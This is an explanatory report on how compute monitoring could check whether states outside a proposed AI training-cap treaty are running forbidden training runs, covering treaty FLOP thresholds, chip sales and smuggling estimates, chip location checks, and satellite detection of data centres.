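# Compute monitoring and AI training runs by states outside a treaty

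## What would a treaty on AI training limit, and why do states outside it matter?

Compute monitoring is the continuous tracking of specialised AI chips and the data centres that house them. It covers where they are, how many exist and, where access allows, what their owners do with them. Several researchers want an international treaty that relies on it. The treaty would cap the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use to train a single AI system, but it would bind only the states that sign. A state that stays out, or joins and later leaves, could train systems above the cap. The signatories would then want to know how far it had got and how long they had to respond. Whether monitoring can provide this information in time also affects the treaty's terms, especially how much notice it can require from a member that wants to leave.

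### Training runs and how to measure them

An AI model such as a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. A computer passes data through the model, compares the output with the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats these steps an enormous number of times. A training run is this whole process from start to finish.

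In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full treaty that defines training broadly. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI until it can proceed safely. Their definition covers pre-training, the first and largest stage, and post-training, the later adjustments, which have a lower limit. Any further training of a model older than the treaty counts as post-training. Otherwise, a developer could improve an existing powerful model under the higher limit for pre-training.

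Developers state the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. Treaty drafts count FLOP slightly differently, so the same number in two drafts may describe slightly different runs. Scher and colleagues count in 16-bit arithmetic or in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher figure. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) counts 32-bit operations.

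Hardware speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). The usual reference chip is the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, which Scher and colleagues rate at 990 trillion operations per second. A cluster of other chips with the combined speed of 1,000 H100s counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents. The size of a training run, in total operations, is the cluster's peak speed multiplied by the running time and by the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. At half of peak speed, one H100 would need about 64 years to perform 10^24 operations, 16 would need four years, and 230 would need roughly 100 days.

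This arithmetic is the basis for one of the draft's central rules. Signatories must move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, into monitored facilities. A smaller cluster would take too long to complete a forbidden run.

### Why the drafts regulate chips

Software can be copied for almost nothing, moved across borders easily and changed in an instant, but hardware cannot, as Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human*. He compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Few companies can make the chips. According to MIRI, Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all of them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch the finest circuits.

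Training is also the stage at which a developer needs the most hardware in one place. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary external drive. Barnett doubts that a state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A cap on training has to work before the model exists, because afterwards the signatories would have to track down copies of its weights.

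Compute is still an imperfect thing to cap. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Researchers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls threefold each year, and Barnett reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Even at the slowest of these rates, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^23 in about two years. The drafts therefore allow for lower caps later, and the MIRI draft restricts research that would reduce the compute needed for training.

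### How high the caps would be

Miotti's 2023 draft banned systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulated those above 10^21. Later proposals set caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", and Miotti and several co-authors made another proposal in *A Narrow Path* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the thresholds from these two proposals and from those of Aguirre and of Scher and colleagues. The last column below is a calculation that again assumes chips run at half of peak speed.

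| Draft | Cap on one training run | Lower thresholds | H100s that reach the cap in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP | about 230 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, given as an example | None fixed | about 2,300 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | about 230,000 |
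| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Reporting above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | about 230,000 |

The 10^25 entry is less clearly a strict cap than the others. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as one, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite and that would trigger "higher scrutiny". The two drafts with the highest caps also limit computing speed, to 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* and 10^20 FLOP/s in Aguirre's plan.

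The thousandfold spread reflects a disagreement about how much risk to accept under uncertainty. Nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, so Scher and colleagues argue that the cap should be low. Their cap is below the compute used to train some existing models, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that they estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives another reason for a low cap, which is that algorithms will improve before any treaty takes effect. Aguirre set his cap above the compute used for any system trained at the time of writing. He meant it to block runaway superintelligence, and left less extreme systems to liability law and regulation.

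The lower a treaty sets its cap, the more states outside it can afford to exceed that cap, and the smaller the facilities the signatories would have to find. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, the chips for a training run at 10^24 FLOP cost about $7 million, which almost any government could afford. The chips for a run at 10^27 FLOP cost about $7 billion.

No treaty limiting AI training is in force in December 2026, though governments are discussing AI more generally. The United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios (September 2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After meeting President Xi in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Six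 countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but it sets no common risk limits and neither the United States nor China signed it, The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera (November 2026) in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Britain will pursue through its 2027 G20 presidency, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. As reported, none of these initiatives includes a cap on training.

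### Where the signatories' rights stop

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. A treaty's methods for verifying a training cap therefore apply only to its members. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors must be physically present to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, and a signatory can request a short-notice inspection of a suspect site. A non-signatory has agreed to neither, so signatories have to monitor it through trade records, informants and what arms control treaties call national technical means, which are satellites and other remote intelligence tools that need no permission.

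The draft treaty can't bind states outside it, though some of its language seems to reach that far. Article I reserves for signatories the right to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. For outsiders, this can only be a promise among signatories about what they will sell and tolerate. The article also doesn't require signatories to enforce the ban abroad. According to MIRI's *Summary*, they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" that others take.

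A state can consent to inspections without joining a treaty, though. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan, which is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but admits international nuclear inspectors under a separate three-way agreement. A state outside an AI treaty could similarly open its data centres to inspectors.

### What an outsider can do to the cap

A state outside the treaty can overtake the signatories because the cap limits the size of their training runs but not the outsider's. Even a state that was far behind roughly matches them in compute once it can carry out a run at the cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes as the representative case a lagging non-signatory that has acquired enough chips for such a run and is starting to build the facilities. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would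 catch up after about six months if the United States paused alone. If the United States and China paused together, they guessed, the next competitor might take a couple of years. Both guesses assume that nobody enforces the cap on outsiders.

A state outside the treaty needs skilled researchers as well as chips to train a frontier model, and those researchers can come from signatory states. Companies could move forbidden research to a laboratory abroad, and researchers could emigrate. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to contribute to such research, so MIRI worries that even a few departures would give an outsider's programme disproportionate help. The MIRI draft forbids signatories' citizens and firms from assisting banned research anywhere in the world, and this ban doesn't require the host state's consent. Enforcing it requires knowing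 who has left and what they are working on.

A state outside the treaty may also give members a reason to withdraw. MIRI warns that if members learn that a state is racing for superintelligence, and doubt that anyone can stop it, those with their own hardware "may abandon compliance with the agreement and join the race instead". Finke sees a possible legal basis for withdrawal in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances, and thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of pulling ahead is a likely example. Article 62 looks hard to use, however, because the change must have undermined an essential basis of the original consent, it must radically transform the obligations still to be performed, and the parties must not have foreseen it. If a treaty has whole articles on non-signatories, its parties have plainly foreseen them. A worried member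 would more likely use the treaty's own withdrawal clause, which under the proposals would require between four and twelve months' notice.

The signatory bases each of these decisions on its estimate of what the outsider has. If it cannot see what the outsider is doing, it may leave the treaty over a build-up that is not happening, or stay in while a real one continues.

### Few chips, many chips, and former signatories

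The danger from a state outside the treaty depends mainly on the hardware it already has. MIRI argues that most of the problem disappears if the state has few AI chips and the signatories refuse to sell it more. Such a state could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and its existing chips would wear out. It could still host researchers and improve algorithms, but MIRI expects that it would need many years to offset the signatories' compute advantage through research alone. This argument is plausible under a cap of 10^27 FLOP but harder to accept under MIRI's own cap of 10^24 FLOP. A state could reach that lower cap in a little over three months with 230 H100s, which is a small number by almost any standard.

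A state that already owns many chips may not need to buy or build any more, which would leave the signatories nothing new to observe. Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might manage a small number of such states, but that tracking chips would become infeasible if these states held enough untracked hardware. The absolute number of chips outside the system matters more than their share of the world total, because even a small share could be enough for a forbidden run. MIRI proposes getting these states to join, arguing that most of them depend on trade with the United States, China or both. Finke assumes that China and all of NATO have signed, which leaves outsiders with far less capacity. Neither assumption has been tested, and the nuclear precedent is mixed. The NPT has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever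 joining.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and went on to develop nuclear weapons. The United Nations still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. MIRI thinks states that leave an AI treaty would also pose an outsized risk, since the signatories are likely to hold most of the world's AI hardware and a departing member could take a large share of it. That state would also know from experience what the inspectors look for. Unlike with other outsiders, the remaining signatories would have a verified list of its chips and their locations, but the list would start to go out of date as soon as the inspectors left.

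## What can chip production and sales records reveal about a non-signatory?

When a state leaves the treaty, the remaining signatories still have the inspectors' old list of its chips, but they have to estimate from outside how many chips a state has if it never admitted inspectors. Analysts usually start with an estimate of how many AI chips have been made worldwide, subtract those whose owners they can identify, and treat the remainder as the most that anyone could be hiding.

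### Counting from the factory to the owner

An analyst can start counting chips at the manufacturers because there are few of them. In an AI chip, pieces of silicon called logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory supply them with data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory on a shared base. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at comparable scale. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the memory in quantity for leading chips. Since a chip needs all of these inputs, an analyst can use one supplier's output to check the figures for another. If the governments that host these firms joined the treaty, they could record each new chip from the factory to the data centre that installs it.

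Without such records, analysts work from sales. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, uses company earnings, analysts' figures and press reports to estimate how many chips each designer has sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* then assigns the chips to buyers, using vendors' disclosures and reports of large purchases. Sales dates are only a rough guide to when chips come into use. A vendor records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, and the chips can take weeks or months more to reach a data centre and start work. Sales figures also exclude unsold stock.

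Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's figures for this sum:

| Step | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| AI chips made worldwide | 20.2 |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 |
| Remainder | 4.5 |
| Part of the remainder attributed to China | 1.12 |
| Part of the remainder with other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 |

A hidden cluster can only contain chips that exist and that nobody has traced, so the number of untraced chips limits its size. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of the 4.5 million and leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for, which they take as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That estimate is their judgement, and the subtraction alone supports only a limit of 4.5 million, or 3.36 million outside China. Both the one million and the 4.5 million cover hidden chips worldwide, and any single state would probably hold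 far fewer.

This bound is more useful when the training cap is higher. At half of peak speed, a million H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 23 days, and 230,000 could finish it in 100 days. Those 230,000 are roughly 1 percent of all the chips in the table, a gap that an accountant might notice. A 100-day run at MIRI's cap needs only 230 chips, about one in every 88,000, and no estimate built from earnings statements is accurate enough to rule out a gap that small.

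Even at the larger scale, the errors are big. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category for other owners. The mistake inflated that category and the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the entire bound on hidden capacity.

### How the sum has changed

The industry is already larger than the table shows. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the table's total. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped another 2 million in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

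If the untraceable share stayed at the roughly 5 percent that Koopmanschap and Barten estimated, untraceable chips would pass 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The share may well fall, because the largest buyers are taking more of the supply. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But the share would have to fall quickly to keep the untraceable total at 1 million H100-equivalents, which Nvidia now produces in about sixteen days.

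### Tracking chips when a state makes its own

Signatories could instead search for data centres directly, for example with satellites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would use both methods but expect tracking chips to be more reliable. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and distributed training would let a state split one run across many modest facilities instead of using a large one. Chips are also closer to the activity that a treaty regulates, and their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

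Under this method, inspectors first locate the chips, either at the factory or through declarations and visits, and then use cameras or devices on the chips to keep track of them. For a non-signatory, only the factory check is available. The signatories could count what their own firms ship to it from the day the treaty starts, but they would have no verified inventory of the chips it already had. They also could not track any chips the state made for itself.

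China is the important case. According to Epoch AI, Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Together they will have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. That is still nominally nearly four times what a training run of 10^27 FLOP over 100 days requires, but the actual margin is smaller because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and its chips reach a smaller share of their rated speed.

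Epoch could make this estimate partly because Huawei still depends on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch worked out the 2026 figure by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support:

- 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory that the Chinese firm CXMT could supply
- 430,000 with memory stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in 2025
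- 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 with newly smuggled memory

About a third of the chips therefore rely on foreign memory. Epoch assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile this year, and after that foreign suppliers' records will account for less of its production. The estimate is already uncertain, since Huawei's output could equal up to 6 percent of Nvidia's at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. If Nvidia produces what Epoch expects, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, half a million more than the central estimate. The difference would be enough for two training runs at 10^27 FLOP.

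The bottlenecks that help analysts also limit Huawei's production. American export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, and Epoch expects Chinese chipmakers to be limited to older processes until at least the end of the decade. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. China would then be far behind the leading companies, but this would not be enough to keep it under a compute cap. One percent of Nvidia's 2026 output is 230,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 100-day training run at 10^27 FLOP.

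Scher and Thiergart's argument is much stronger if China signs. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a covert factory for frontier AI chips today, because such a factory is too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Most states other than China would have to get their chips from someone else, legally or through smugglers.

### What smuggling does to the count

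The best evidence on smuggling comes from China, which has been buying Nvidia chips in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's compute. The trade grew from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

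Epoch estimated the total in two ways. In the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted from legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised this to about 530,000. In the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000. The results are fairly close, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because both depend on very uncertain inputs. Epoch had to guess what share of diverted chips is ever discovered, and used a range of 10 to 80 percent. The number of sellers in 2025 was almost as uncertain. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

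Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. In sales records, the transaction would look like an ordinary purchase by a company outside China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may not all have gone to China. Nvidia could find the gap because it was able to count the equipment on site, which a non-signatory's government could refuse to allow.

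Customs data offer another check, since the exporting and importing countries should both record the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. However, this check works only if the receiving country publishes honest figures, and a state preparing a secret training run would have good reason to stop doing so.

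When Epoch added smuggled chips to its ownership data in April 2026, it changed its estimate of who holds the world's chips but not of how many exist. If all 660,000 smuggled chips had previously been counted under other owners, moving them would raise China's total from 1.12 million to about 1.8 million and reduce that category to 2.7 million. A state can therefore hold far more chips than records show without causing a discrepancy in the world total.

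Small shipments matter most under a low cap. According to Epoch AI, one Chinese vendor told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If those were H100s, a single order could complete a training run at MIRI's cap in roughly 80 to 115 days. A large scheme leaves invoices and eventually makes a supplier suspicious, but an order of this size may leave no evidence that an outside analyst would find.

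### Asking the chip where it is

A more direct approach is to check each chip's location after the sale. In the leading version, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area. The chip's holder can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The chip signs the message with a secret key to prevent another machine from replying in its place.

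Chip tracking seems workable for ordinary exports. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that researchers have demonstrated it on H100s. In March 2026, the American semiconductor industry association called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could track chips. Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing.

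*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, compares the options and favours timed messages backed by physical inspections. CSET expects the system to generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that its "significant shortcomings" have had too little attention.

In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some form of location check for exported AI chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that, on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. A version of the bill offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), gives the Commerce Department one year to act. After that, AI data-centre chips sent abroad would need a "chip security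 mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them.

The word "mechanism" includes timed messages, periodic audits at the buyer's site, and statements from a trusted American company that its chips are all accounted for. Commerce could choose among these and vary them by region. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic inspections give a buyer time to move chips before the auditors arrive, and argues that inspectors should come at random or on very short notice. Huizenga's text doesn't direct Commerce to require hardware changes or remote off switches, and it leaves out chips inside the United States. The duty applies when a chip is exported or transferred, so it seems not to cover chips already in a foreign data centre.

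All of this assumes that the opponent is a smuggler. A government that holds the chips has laboratories and as much time as it likes to tamper with them. Scher and Thiergart identify the secret key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The government may not need the key, because it can disconnect the chips from outside networks and train on them anyway. The signatories would then know that the chips had stopped responding, but not where they were or what they were being used for, and they could not send an inspector without the government's permission.

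A few missing replies to location checks could be due to broken equipment, but if 50,000 chips in one country stopped responding in the same week, the signatories would have good reason to suspect its government. Location checks are probably more useful for detecting this kind of sudden loss of contact than for tracking where chips are. They would not cover chips that China makes for itself.

### Owners, locations and users

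Signatories need to know where the chips are and who is using them, and even a perfect list of owners would not show either. Epoch AI counts rented compute under the cloud company that owns it, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear among the owners. Yet at the end of 2025 they were using about 1.7 million and 1.2 million H100-equivalents respectively, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

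A non-signatory could rent compute in the same way. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. Current US rules generally allow Chinese customers to use cloud services outside China, with some restrictions on users and purposes. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know what China does with compute unless cloud companies must identify their customers.

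If the cloud company operates in a signatory state, this gap is fairly easy to close, because the treaty binds the company and inspectors can enter the building. But the company would have to know who its customers were, and someone would have to notice if a customer split a run among several providers. Few of the proposals deal with this. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the MIRI draft restricts cloud access for states outside the treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues and *A Narrow Path* would have providers check their customers' identities.

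Renting chips in a third country that has not signed the treaty is harder to deal with. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes how Chinese engineers carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia in 2025 and trained models on rented servers with Nvidia chips. Customs records would correctly place those chips in Malaysia. Only the finished weights need to enter China afterwards, and they also fit on a drive. Sometimes even the owner is unclear. The ultimate owners of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with data centres in Malaysia, may have ties to China, according to C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks.

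A government could also seize a foreign company's data centre on its own territory. American cloud companies often build abroad, and their chips count among the 15.7 million with a known owner, so the bound on hidden clusters does not cover them. The government would not have to buy or build anything, but it would need people who could run the equipment, and the owner might be able to disable some of the software first. The company would probably tell the signatories about the seizure at once, but the chips would already be installed and running.

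To judge that risk in advance, they would need to count chips by the country they are in, whoever owns them. Customs records give a rough start. Since 2022, about 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI, which leaves 18 percent for all other countries combined. That share of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the table is about 3.6 million, nearly sixteen times what a 100-day run at 10^27 FLOP needs. Finding the data centres that hold the chips is much harder. Epoch's figures assign 78 percent of the chips in the table to a named company, but its survey of large data centres had located only 15 percent of them.

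## What can satellites and electricity data reveal about a non-signatory?

Analysts can use satellite images of a data centre's cooling equipment to estimate how many chips are inside, even if the government withholds its trade records. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts (MW) has to release about 100 MW into the air or water around it. The cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, and its size indicates roughly how much heat the chips produce.

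### Finding and sizing a data centre from above

A search for data centres usually starts with a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or an existing database, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of the county and found a large patch of cleared land. The buildings on it matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

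Data centres look similar to large warehouses and factories from orbit, so analysts look for a combination of features. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls. High-voltage lines lead to a substation, whose transformers lower the voltage for the site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a building of the right size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Most of these features are visible at a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires about 30 centimetres. The layout also varies between countries, and in China and the United Arab Emirates the substation may be indoors.

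Epoch then works from the cooling equipment to the chips in two steps. It has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves, follows from that:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

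The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The second step converts power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)

For most chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch sets this second overhead at 1.74. A chip rated at 1,000 watts therefore needs 1,740 watts of IT power, so 100 MW of IT power supports about 57,000 such chips.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and Epoch AI's model gives them a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Epoch's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site's IT power at 237 MW. Epoch believes Google has filled the site with several generations of its own TPU chips, so it estimates the compute at 199,000 H100-equivalents,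 or about 1.2 kilowatts each.

The second step is less reliable than the first because it depends on knowing which chips are inside. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW of IT power but only 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, because Huawei's Ascend chips do less computing per watt. An analyst who applied the Omaha ratio to Horinger would overestimate its compute by about three-quarters. This supports part of an objection that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raised in 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they argued that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation accepts that nobody can see the chips but thinks the images are good enough for broad estimates of capacity.

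Power estimates have been more accurate than Heim and Pilz expected. Epoch AI's model produced estimates between 77 and 118 percent of the figures available for comparison, although Epoch had tuned the model on the same data. Epoch expects four in five estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The worst mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

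An error of a factor of 1.4 is tolerable for a treaty. At half of peak speed, 81,000 H100-equivalents would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, and with the error, the true figure could be anywhere from seven to thirteen months. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same site would need about seven hours, so its exact size would hardly matter once the signatories had found it.

Images can also show whether a site is running. At Horinger, Epoch relied on coloured streaks over the cooling fans, which indicate that the blades are turning, and on water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside. It also saw that one of the campus's three zones lacks the cooling that AI chips need. Epoch's analysis suggests that satellites are more likely to distinguish AI data centres from others than Scher and Thiergart thought, at least at large sites. But Epoch also used information from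 inside China, including a local government's announcement that one building had passed its completion filing and a reported occupancy rate for the server racks, which it used to scale its chip estimates. A government preparing a secret training run could stop publishing both.

### How much of the world's compute Epoch has located

The 15 percent figure that Koopmanschap and Barten used is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published on 4 November 2025, when the survey covered 13 sites, all in the United States. Those sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers had received by then. Koopmanschap and Barten applied the percentage to a larger total, 20.2 million, and 2.5 million is 12 percent of that.

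On 16 September 2026, the survey covered an estimated 44 percent of world AI compute across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By late November it had grown to 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch estimated coverage at 46 percent on 3 December, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Coverage had roughly tripled in thirteen months, even as the industry grew quickly.

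Epoch doesn't publish the share of this compute outside the United States. It says only that most of the sites are American and that its coverage abroad is expanding, partly because it accepts smaller sites there. The foreign sites include Horinger and two in the Malaysian state of Johor. One of the Johor sites, at 473 MW, is among the largest in the survey.

A small public group did this with commercial images, and intelligence agencies with better satellites could presumably do more. But the owners of these data centres were not hiding them. Many had announced them, and American local governments often put the permits online. Epoch also concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later, and thinks the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold significant compute. The 46 percent measures how much of an open industry Epoch has catalogued, and is a poor guide to the chance of finding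 a site whose owner wants to keep it secret.

### Where detection starts to fail

The usual figure for the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect is 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It comes from one small study, in which Joshua Clymer wrote a program in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). They acknowledge that their limit rests on this single analysis and that smaller facilities may be detectable with more effort. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, also calls facilities above about 10 MW "readily detectable via satellite", but cites Koopmanschap and Barten, so the claim is not independent evidence.

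The study gives limited support for treating 10 MW as the detection threshold. The largest data centre the program missed was 3.2 MW, so the study provides no evidence of failure between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres, and a program that flagged every large building would have the same perfect score above 10 MW.

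Cooling, however, gives a physical reason to expect a limit near this size. Large cooling towers and water-cooled chiller plants are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. Smaller clusters can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or an office. The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis for a data centre that nobody is trying to hide.

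| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | View from above | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal | Comparable to heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size | Stands out, but resembles a paper mill, chemical plant or cryptocurrency mine |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Resembles a hospital, supermarket or cold store |
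| 100 | 100 kW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Lost among millions of commercial customers |

Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, which may help with some sites of around 1,000 H100-equivalents. They still show only the outside, and a site of 100 H100-equivalents has nothing distinctive on the outside. They also need access to the country's airspace, which a hostile government will refuse. Electricity records require the local utility's cooperation. Satellites are the only method in the table that works without anyone's consent.

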